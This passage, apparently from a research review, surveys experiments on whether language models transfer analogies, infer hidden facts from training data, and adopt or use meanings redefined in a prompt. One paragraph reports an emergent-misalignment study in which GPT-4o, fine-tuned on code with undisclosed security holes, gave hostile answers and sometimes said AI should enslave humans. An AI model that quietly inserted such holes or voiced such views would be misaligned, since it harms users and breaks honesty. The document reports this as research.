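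Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the failures came from difficulty with counting. To see that n comes one place after t in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find positions in a list, and language models of the time were bad at this. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of such an alphabet, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time. They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to convert the letters into position numbers, and it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7 per cent, and the version with code did no better when told not to use it. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing also helped, but not as much. GPT-4's mistakes resembled people's too,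 as 38 per cent of them followed some other valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's mistakes.

Difficulty with counting is a good explanation for the failures with shuffled alphabets, but it is unlikely to be GPT-4's only problem. Lewis and Mitchell also gave people and models grids of digits with one cell missing, which they had to fill by finding the pattern across the rows and columns. GPT-4 solved 81 per cent when the gap was at the bottom right but only 48 per cent when it could be anywhere. People did slightly better when the gap could be anywhere, solving 77 per cent compared with 72 per cent when it was at the bottom right. Moving the gap adds no counting, and on a simple grid GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions. A likelier reason for GPT-4's lower score is that when the gap comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what a language model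 learns to predict. In GPT-4's favour, replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its score.

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) added children to the comparison. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave five puzzles in ordinary letters to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four language models, then gave them versions of the same puzzles in Greek letters and in an invented list of symbols. The table shows the percentage each group solved.

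| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| **Children** | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| **GPT-4o** | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| **Claude 3.5** | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o beat the children by 23 points on Latin letters but lost to them by 19 on symbols. The University of Amsterdam's news item *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) reports the symbol result as 67 per cent for children against 34 for AI. The 34 per cent matches the average of four models, whose scores ranged from 14 to 48.

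Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, so not knowing the order can't explain why it solved fewer puzzles in symbols. But all four models were worse at naming the letter two places away, which fits the counting explanation. The models could use at most ten tokens, or word fragments, for each answer, too few to work anything out in writing.

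The dispute is therefore partly about which system is being tested. GPT-4 with a tool for running code applied the rule to an unfamiliar alphabet, while GPT-4 alone mostly did not. Both results are correct, and reporting only one will mislead readers about the other system.

### Analogy tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published an altered-alphabet test of the leading models of 2026. The old puzzles would probably give them little trouble, since these models can reason at length before answering and many can run code. The latest letter-string results, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), come from two small models tested on the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, both had largely learned to move the last of three letters forward in the alphabet. Moving the first letter back, as in changing b c d to a c d, was harder. Gemma, one of the two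 models, got the unchanged third letter right every time but the changed letter only 23.6 per cent of the time. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if all three letters were right. If they had given a mark for each letter, Gemma could have earned most of its marks by copying the unchanged letters.

Models trained to reason have also done worse on harder tests. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues gave two such models text versions of Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion puzzles used in IQ tests. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86.6 per cent of the standard set but only 17.0 per cent of a harder one, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6 to 23.2 per cent. However, the harder set also had longer inputs, wider ranges of values and simulated uncertainty about what was in the picture, so the fall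 can't be attributed to difficulty with analogy alone. Webb and colleagues objected to the shuffled alphabets for much the same reason. Newer models have since replaced both o3-mini and R1.

A correct answer can also mislead. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles built around simple ideas such as inside and outside, and asked them to state the rule they had used. The best models' rules often relied on surface shortcuts instead of the idea the puzzle was meant to test. Any test of transfer can easily include a request for the rule, though a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer.

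*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a task in which the solver uses the meanings of words to complete a pattern of meaningless strings. Claude 3 did as well as people, but two other models did not. As the survey notes, a general conclusion would require more than one experimental set-up.

### Joining facts scattered through training data

In these puzzles, both halves of the analogy are in the prompt. People who hope AI will connect distant fields usually want it to combine facts it saw separately in training, which is harder. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by hiding the names of some cities in the training data.

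The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction between the coded city and a known one, without identifying the coded city. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement revealed the coded city's location, and the researchers added noise so that the distances wouldn't match figures the model had memorized. A person could find the city by drawing circles on a globe, and the model had to do something equivalent during training, because the later questions included no distances and it could not write out its reasoning.

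When asked to name the hidden city, the fine-tuned models were right 56 per cent of the time on average. They might have scored well on one city by often answering "Paris" whatever the code name, so Treutlein and colleagues used a baseline that measured how often the models gave the same answer to questions about the other code names. The models consistently beat it. The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without written reasoning, and it essentially failed. The fine-tuned models therefore probably inferred the cities during training instead of recalling the distances when questioned.

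In one question, the researchers asked for a typical food of the hidden city and offered foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers. To answer for City 50337, a model has to connect the code name to France and then France to its food, without writing down the step in between. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent. Treutlein and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who studied the internal activations of language models and found evidence that the models can take such an unwritten step.

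Other tasks gave more uneven results. In one, the training data consisted of inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. The models could write correct definitions for most of the simpler ones, and in a separate run they also defined x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in training text. When they had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and the open model Llama 3 gave similar results on the one task they repeated with it.

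This is strong evidence of cross-domain inference, since the models used distances to answer questions about cooking, and nothing in the fine-tuning data connected the two. It is weak evidence of conceptual change, because GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, including its country, food and location, and the fine-tuning gave that concept another name. A harder test could give a code name to a place that no text describes, such as a point in the middle of the Pacific, and ask about its daylight and nearest land. The model would then have to form a concept of the place, because it would have no existing one to attach the code name to.

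Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in domains that nobody meant to affect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and in much smaller models.

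The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone does not explain it. Something about the assistant's intentions therefore seems to have spread to other subjects. This generalization is very broad, but it need not involve a new concept. Ordinary training text contains plenty of malicious characters, so the fine-tuning may have made the model apply an existing concept of malice to its own answers.

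### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

GPT-3.5's training data had already included text about Paris before researchers hid the city. A separate question is whether a network that learns a domain from raw data also forms the concepts that explain it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets well enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the same orbits with a law of force, which also applied to things that Kepler's ellipses did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network to predict planetary positions, then tested whether it had also learned Newton's law.

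Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a Transformer to predict each next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. To see what else it had learned, they measured its inductive bias, which is a system's tendency to settle on some rules rather than others when many rules fit the few examples it has. A physicist given a few unexplained numbers about planets would first try rules involving mass and distance. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should also favour such rules.

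The inductive-bias probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler cases, a walker on a row of five squares. The network sees only strings of moves, where R means one square to the right, L one to the left, and a third symbol means staying put. The walker starts on square 1, so both R and RRL end on square 2, while RR ends on square 3. The probe has five steps:

1. State the world model being tested, which is a claim about what the answers should depend on. Here they should depend only on the walker's final square.
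2. Label each square 0 or 1 at random, and make a small dataset of move strings, each with the label of the square where it ends. Repeat this with new random labels to get 100 datasets of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each dataset.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new strings and record the labels they predict.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of strings, to see whether the copies treat strings that end on the same square alike and tell apart those that don't.

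Vafa and colleagues express the comparison in two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Suppose four copies predict 1, 0, 1, 1 for the string R and 1, 0, 0, 1 for RRL. They agree in three cases out of four, so R-IB is 0.75, whereas a network that tracked the square would score 1. If the copies predict 1, 1, 0, 1 for RR, they match their predictions for R in two cases out of four, so D-IB is 0.5. That is as good as we can expect, because two squares with random labels will share a label half the time. We have to read the scores together, because a network that gave every string the same label would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores in their tables so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

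For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the state. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

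They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, and its predictions were poor. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The regression instead found formulas such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. It recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it.

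The five different formulas are better evidence that the network had no stable law of gravity than that it had five. Each formula was fitted to a random sample of predictions from the same test data, and symbolic regression returns some formula even for predictions that follow no simple law. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

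Another objection is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could hardly have learned that mass from positions. In the force experiment, the researchers partly addressed this by including two known force values from each test system in the training set. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where the masses do affect the motion. The formula recovered from that network was m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

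The same probe was also applied to a Transformer trained on game records from the board game Othello. The network chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but it had only a weak tendency to treat games alike when they led to the same board. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It seems to have grouped positions by which moves were legal, which suited its training task, without fully representing where the pieces were. Its training still helped with new questions about the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for a network that had not learned the game first. So a system can transfer something useful without having the concept that a person would use.

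Large language models have an advantage over these networks because Newton's law appears many times in their training data. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the values were forces. Most of the results across five solar systems were poor. The models could certainly have stated the law if asked, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. The test was too small to settle much, and all three models are now old. Zhang (2026) reports in *Can AI achieve an "Einstein-style" scientific breakthrough?* that one of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, still thinks AI models cannot infer general laws from sparse data.

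### Using transfer to detect a change of concept

A system that succeeds at transfer has usually applied a representation to a task other than the one that produced it, so we can call that representation flexibly deployable. But the concept behind it may not have changed. GPT-4, for example, solved the shuffled-alphabet puzzles by converting letters to position numbers, and it already had the concept of position in a sequence. Webb and colleagues rightly point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones.

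Failure is even harder to interpret. GPT-4 failed at the puzzles largely because it could not count places in a list. The orbit network probably never formed a concept of force, and o3 had the concept but did not apply it. All three gave wrong answers, and only the additional tests, such as giving GPT-4 a way to count, help separate the causes.

Transfer can still help detect conceptual change if the tester measures it before and after the supposed change. For example, a child who has separated weight from density will sort covered blocks differently from before, and will also do better with boxes of dots that nobody has taught her to sort. A tester can likewise give a system the same set of varied problems both times. A few answers should differ if only a belief has changed, but if a concept has changed, the system should group cases differently, even in fields it has had no new information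 about.

The inductive-bias probe suits this kind of test because it measures which cases a network treats as alike. Its main limitation, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tester must specify the world model in advance. She can check whether a network has acquired Newton's concept of force, but she could easily miss a useful concept that nobody has thought of, the kind that matters most in research mathematics.

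## Testing whether a meaning given in the prompt is adopted and used

A test of revision on request is easier to set up than a test of transfer, because the tester supplies the new meaning and can work out in advance what should follow from it. However, a model may adopt a new meaning and still be unable to use it. Researchers who can read a model's activations have found ways to test adoption and use separately.

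### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

A task called graph tracing gives familiar words new relations to one another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk starts on one word and repeatedly moves up, down, left or right to a neighbouring word. The prompt lists the words in the order visited and can exceed a thousand words, but it doesn't mention the grid. The model has to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last word counts as correct.

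The researchers mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 words, then plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. As the walk got longer, the points came to form a grid, with each word close to its neighbours. When the words were instead arranged on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, presumably because both are fruit, but almost opposite each other by a late layer, matching the positions the researchers had given them. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so activations can reorganize without any change to the weights.

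A plot reduces thousands of numbers to two, so Park and colleagues also measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. It adds up the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the grid:

E = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations of two neighbouring words, and the sum counts each pair of neighbours once. Suppose three words form a chain A-B-C, and each activation is a single number. If the activations of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 1, the energy is (0 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. If they are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. The second energy is lower because B's activation lies between those of its neighbours.

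Energy also falls if all the activations move closer together. Dividing the first set of positions by ten reduces the energy from 5 to 0.05 without improving the order. To prevent this, a tester can divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs, including A and C. That sum is 6 in both arrangements, so the normalized energies are 5/6 = 0.83 and 2/6 = 0.33. Shrinking all the positions by the same factor doesn't change these values.

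In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict.

Every context changes a model's activations, so a change in activations is not enough to show a change of meaning. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about a thousand words into a neutral sentence and into others that drew attention to, for example, their sensory properties. Each word's activations moved by a different amount and in a different direction, but Hu and colleagues describe the concepts as stable because their relations to one another remained consistent. Graph tracing is a better candidate for a change of meaning because it does change the relations between concepts, so that "apple" becomes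 a neighbour of "bird" and moves away from "orange".

### A simpler explanation of the grid

The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model can predict the next word without the grid. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the walk, the model can predict "bird" the next time it reads "apple". Such a guess is always valid because consecutive words in a walk are neighbours on the grid.

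Language models contain induction circuits, which do this kind of copying. These circuits consist of two kinds of attention head, which are components that move information from one place in the text to another. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activations. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next.

The post tests the idea by switching off some of Llama's 1,024 heads. The intact model put about 90 per cent of its probability on valid next words. This fell to about 40 per cent without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30 per cent without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it by only about 5 percentage points. The grid was still visible in the activations when the induction heads were off and the predictions were poor, so having the grid was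 not enough to predict well.

The grid disappeared when the previous-token heads were off, which suggests that these heads produce it. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so the heads mix each word's activations with those of its neighbours. Suppose the three words in the chain A-B-C start with unrelated activations, represented as arrows of length 1 at right angles. Every squared distance is then 2, and the normalized energy is 4/6 = 0.67. Adding to each word the average of its neighbours turns A into A + B, B into B + ½A + ½C, and C into C + B. The squared distances from A to B and from B to C fall to 0.5, while the distance from A to C doesn't change. The normalized energy is now 1/3 = 0.33, the same as for three words in order on a line, although no step infers their order. The post reports that a single round of such mixing turned 16 random patterns into a clear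 four-by-four grid.

The explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the first words of the prompt but the grid appears only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which each word's activations cluster together as the prompt gets longer, and the clusters move towards the shape of the graph from one layer to the next. Park and colleagues also report a preliminary experiment in which altering the activations along the two plotted directions affected the model's predictions, so the model may partly use the grid to make them.

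Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* that the model does more than copy. They tested Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, on unseen five-word walks on a grid of 36 words. It favoured valid neighbours, and putting an exact copy of the test walk earlier in the prompt made almost no difference. However, they ruled out only earlier appearances of stretches of four or more words. An induction circuit needs only pairs, and a thousand-word walk on a grid that size will include nearly all neighbouring pairs. A stricter test would keep some of those pairs out of the walk and test the model on them.

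### When the new order conflicts with an old one

Unlike "apple" and "bird" in the grid, the days of the week have a strong prior relation, and in many models their activations already form a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order and gave the model examples of which days were now neighbours. The calendar ring remained in the first two principal components of the activations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model predicted the new neighbours well even though the calendar order still dominated its activations.

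David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, a July preprint from the company Zenity, report the opposite. Without giving examples, they told the model in the prompt that the calendar had been redefined, listed the days in the only valid order and said that the normal order did not apply. They then ranked pairs of days by their expected distance on a ring and correlated this ranking with the ranking by distance in the activations. A score of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the largest model they tested, a Gemma with 31 billion weights, the activations scored 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the old one. Months and the hours on a clock gave similar results.

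David and Fomin also changed the kind of structure by declaring that the weekdays formed a family tree, with some days as parents of others. The days then grouped by their depth in the tree, and the ring disappeared. Relabeling a stored ring could not produce this result.

They attribute the difference from Park and colleagues' result partly to the written rule, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

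| | Park and colleagues | David and Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| **How the model gets the new order** | Examples of neighbouring days | A written rule that also cancels the old order |
| **Main model** | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B |
| **Where researchers read the activations** | At the names of the days | At the end of the prompt, just before the answer |
| **Dominant order** | Old | New |

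Both of the other differences seem to matter. Llama 3.1 8B was also among David and Fomin's models, and it scored only 0.08 for the new order even with a written rule. When they read Gemma's activations at the name of the day, as Park and colleagues had done, they too found the old order, which the new one replaced only towards the end of the sentence. A written rule may still be more effective than examples, but finding out would require trying both on the same model and reading the activations in the same place, which neither team did.

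David and Fomin went further than Park and colleagues in testing whether the model uses the new order. They asked Gemma which day came after a given day, such as Monday, and replaced its activations for "Monday" with those for "Wednesday", a technique called activation patching. Under the scrambled calendar, the model always answered with the day that followed Wednesday in that order. With the ordinary calendar, the same replacement produced Thursday. Replacing the activations with random numbers of the same overall size produced such answers no more often than chance (one in seven).

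This is good evidence that the model reads which day the question is about and applies the order in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the ring in its activations to get the answer, because the model could instead find Wednesday in the written list and read off the next item. David and Fomin concede that they did not identify which part of the activations carries the answer.

Some recent evidence makes this kind of look-up plausible. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear," and recorded how the activations changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. With lists of four facts, he averaged the change over many lists for each possible switch, such as from the first fact to the third. He then added one of these averages to the activations for a question about a new list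 with different names and foods. Across all switches, Qwen2.5 7B answered with the fact at the intended position 84 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 36 per cent of the time. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. The models apparently found facts by their order in the text.

In David and Fomin's scrambled calendar, the new order of the days is also the order in which the prompt mentions them, so the result could reflect only the order of mention. This objection is weaker for the family tree, since its depth structure survived when they shuffled the lines of the prompt. A tester could do the same with the calendar by stating each link between days in a separate sentence and shuffling the sentences.

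The models' answers also suggest that they looked up the new order of the week in the prompt rather than learning it, since someone who has learned an order can count ahead in it without going back to the list. The three most capable models were always right about the next day in the new order, but they made mistakes when asked for the day two or more steps ahead, although they could count that far in the ordinary calendar. Over questions of one to six steps, Gemma 31B was right 57 per cent of the time and Qwen 27B 44 per cent when they had to answer at once. When the prompt told them to write out each step, they scored 100 and 99 per cent.

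### Whether the model can use the grid for something else

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the structure they pick up from a random walk. They introduced the distinction between inert and deployable representations. They studied three sizes of Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. All four models learned to represent these structures, though in some cases the pattern later deteriorated.

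The first experiment only delayed the prediction. In one condition, the walk appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting symbols later. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first condition but performed poorly in the second, even with longer walks. Yet their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the second.

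If the model used a map of the grid, a short interruption should matter little, because the model could still look up the neighbours of the last word in the walk. The interruption matters more for an induction circuit, because that word no longer comes immediately before the prediction. The result therefore fits the simpler explanation of graph tracing, that the model uses an induction circuit.

The second experiment, called adaptive world modelling, used the same grid for a new task. The prompt began with a random walk, followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "go two rows down". The model then had to apply the rule to a word not in the examples. Because the words were arbitrary, their ordinary meanings didn't help, and the model had to use their positions on the grid.

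All four models did badly. Their best results were about 40 per cent, on the four-by-four grid, for the rules "one row down" and "two rows down". Even this may overstate how much they used the grid. When the rule is to move one step, the answer is always a neighbour of the given word, so a solver can ignore the examples and guess any word that appeared next to the given word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculated how often this would work. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The first has only one neighbour, so the guess is always right, and the other 14 have two, so it is right half the time. The average is (1 + 7)/15, or 53 per cent. On the four-by-four grid it is 33 per cent, not far below the models' best results.

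This shortcut fails when the rule is "two rows down", because the answer is never next to the given word in the walk. But another shortcut is available, and Lepori and colleagues' baselines don't cover it. On a four-by-four grid, the rule pairs each of the eight words in the top two rows with one of the eight words in the bottom two. The prompt showed six of these pairs, which used 12 of the 16 words. The question uses a thirteenth, so the answer must be one of the remaining three. Guessing among those three would be right a third of the time, so a score of about 40 per cent is only weak evidence that a model has learned where the words are on the grid.

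Two further checks by Lepori and colleagues help to explain the failure. To test whether the models had represented the grid well but couldn't work out the rule from the examples, they replaced the walk with a list of every word and its coordinates. The models then did much better, and some scored over 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid, so most of the difficulty wasn't in finding the rule. The researchers also compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the examples. The activations reflected the grid less well in the examples, where the model needed it. We would also expect this if the grid came from mixing each word with the one before it, because in the examples the preceding word is no longer always a neighbour.

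The models might also have failed to connect the examples to the walk. Lepori and colleagues put three solved versions of the task at the start of the prompt, but the models still did poorly.

Hosseini and colleagues found a similar divide using a different measurement. In grid walks, the path that Gemma 2's activations traced from word to word became straighter as the prompt got longer, and the model's predictions improved as the path straightened. In tasks that required inferring a rule from question-and-answer examples, the path straightened only in repetitive parts such as the template, and the straightening was not correlated with whether the model answered correctly. They suggest that models use different methods for continuing a sequence and for applying a rule. Adaptive world modelling requires a model to use what it learned by the first method when it applies the second.

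A model that fails such a task may still have a good map and use it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes networks that place situations close together if they allow the same next moves, much as the Othello network seemed to do. When a network confuses two such situations, its behaviour can suggest an incoherent map even though the map is accurate and the network relies on it. Lepori and colleagues have a stronger case that the grid was inert than low scores alone would provide, because they also checked the activations and whether the models could learn the rule.

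### Results for reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues also tested adaptive world modelling on four models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Such a model could describe the grid in words and work from that description, so it wouldn't need to represent the grid in its activations. Most of the four did clearly better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

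Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the researchers supplied the coordinates, so the models had no trouble with the rules. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but a description counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models scored higher, though still not perfectly, when they were told the size of the grid and that the examples linked one position to another.

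The failure is harder to diagnose here than with the open models, because the researchers could not read the activations of Gemini or GPT-5 to check whether the models had worked out the positions and then failed to use them. Rebuilding a grid from a 1,500-word walk is also a substantial puzzle. The walk doesn't indicate which direction is down, so a solver has to infer it from the examples. Lines are simpler, and they were also presented as pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk, so the performance gap between lines and grids may not be due to shape alone. A model that can run code could probably rebuild the grid from a list of neighbours, just as GPT-4 used code to convert shuffled letters into positions.

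Written reasoning did not always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to a very short chain of reasoning generally made it worse at both this task and next-word prediction. But Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning, especially when it had to predict the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without a faulty chain of reasoning to follow, it relied on its activations instead.

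These models date from 2025, and there appear to be no published scores on the task for the leading models of autumn 2026. A more recent paper, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), tests a wider range of shapes, including a grid of triangles and a grid whose opposite edges join up. It reports that a few worked examples can get a model to use the structure it has picked up. The paper counts something as a world representation only if researchers can recover it from the activations and it contributes causally to the predictions, a standard similar to that of Lepori and colleagues. Their finding that such representations are largely inert may therefore depend on how the tester presents the task.

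### Redefining familiar terms and conventions

Grids and scrambled calendars are easy to score but unlike most user requests. Other researchers change a definition or convention inside an ordinary problem. Wu and colleagues made this approach well known with *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), which tested language models on familiar tasks with one assumption changed. In base nine, for example, 14 + 27 is 42, because the number after 8 is written as 10. The models, including GPT-4, often had some success on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. Since the method of addition is the same in base nine and base ten, Wu and colleagues suspected that the models relied partly on procedures specific to the versions they had seen in training.

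An invented word has no old meaning to compete with the one given in the prompt. Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *WINODICT*, took sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to and replaced the key word with an invented one. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. If "big" is replaced with "plorn", the model has to understand what "plorn" means to find the answer. This tests whether the model can use a definition in an inference, not just repeat it. However, "plorn" is only another name for a concept the model already has, so the model could succeed by relabelling that concept.

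When a prompt redefines a familiar quantity, a model may still use the old meaning. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, assigned new values to well-known physical constants and units of measure. For instance, a tester might say that a minute now has 100 seconds and ask how many seconds there are in three minutes. Stringli and colleagues found that models tended to return to the values they had memorized. The form of the prompt and answer made a difference but did not prevent this. Larger models did worse than smaller ones and were more likely to be confident when wrong.

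David and Fomin found that size had the opposite effect, with only their larger models fully replacing the old calendar with the new one. This may be because their prompt gave the whole new order and asked only about that order. In a physics problem, the new value of a constant is one detail among several, and the rest looks just like problems in which the old value was correct. A larger model will have learned the usual solution more thoroughly. The models also came from different generations, so neither result supports a general claim that larger models are better or worse at adopting new meanings.

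Most of these tests mark each answer as right or wrong, which can hide a partial change. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) measured partial change in eight models that take in images as well as text. The models were given video clips with a measurement that set the scale. If the tester multiplies this reference length by ten, every other length in the scene should also become ten times as large. The researchers plotted the models' answers against the supplied scale on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 means that a model follows the scale completely, and a slope of 0 means that it ignores the scale.

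All eight models followed the scale only in part. Four had a typical slope of about 0.7, so their answers grew about fivefold when they should have grown tenfold. The slope was 0.93 for clips with the background removed but only 0.42 for ordinary internet footage, where answers grew less than threefold instead of tenfold. This is probably because ordinary footage is full of things whose usual size the model has learned, so its answer is a compromise between the supplied scale and the familiar one. The paper also reports that two models could apply the relevant physical law to questions about ratios but did not apply it when they had to answer in metres.

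The same method would work for many redefinitions. A tester can tell the model that a minute has 50, 80, 100 or 200 seconds, rather than trying only one value, and check how closely its answers follow each change. A model that has adopted the new meaning will follow it at every value, including those far from 60. The tester should also vary how much of the surrounding problem is familiar, because a model may pass with a bare question and fail with a realistic one.

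### The order of checks

A tester with access to a model's activations should first decode the new meaning, then intervene on it, and then test it on a new task. Suppose the prompt says that "heavy" now means heavy for its size. The tester first checks whether the activations for a log, a twig, a ball bearing and an anchor reflect density or weight. She should read them both at the names of the objects and at the end of the prompt, since David and Fomin found different orders in the two places. She also needs the same measurement without the new definition, because the model has already learned which materials are dense and its activations may partly reflect density anyway.

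If density shows up, she changes the activations and checks whether the answer changes. Replacing the log's activations with the ball bearing's should make the model call the log heavy. But as with the scrambled calendar, this would show only that the answer depends on which object the question is about. To test the new meaning, she would have to move the log's activations along the direction that seems to represent density and leave everything else about the log alone. She can compare the result with random changes of the same size, which show how easily the answer shifts for other reasons.

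The new task comes last because a failure on it is hard to interpret without the earlier checks. The tester might ask whether half the log is as heavy as the whole, or which of several objects the model would use to hold down a tent, where the ordinary meaning of "heavy" would lead to a different choice. The prompt must not contain the answer, and some unrelated text should separate the definition from the question. The tester should also work out how well guessing and elimination would do, and run a version that lists each object's density. If the model succeeds with the list and fails without it, even though its activations represented density, that representation probably had no effect on how it did the task. If its activations never represented density, the model may not have taken in the definition.

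If a model is available only through a website or a paid interface, the tester can do only the third check. She can ask the model to state the new definition and the density of each object, then compare its answers with how it solves the task. A correct definition followed by a solution based on ordinary weight suggests that the model took in the new meaning but didn't use it. She can't inspect the model's internals to confirm this, so she should repeat the test with different objects and wording before relying on the result.

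## Testing whether a system notices that its rule has failed

A test of revision on evidence changes the correct rule without telling the system, whereas a new definition in the prompt would signal the change. The system has to detect from its own mistakes that its rule no longer fits, and then find a better one.

### Card sorting with a silent change of rule

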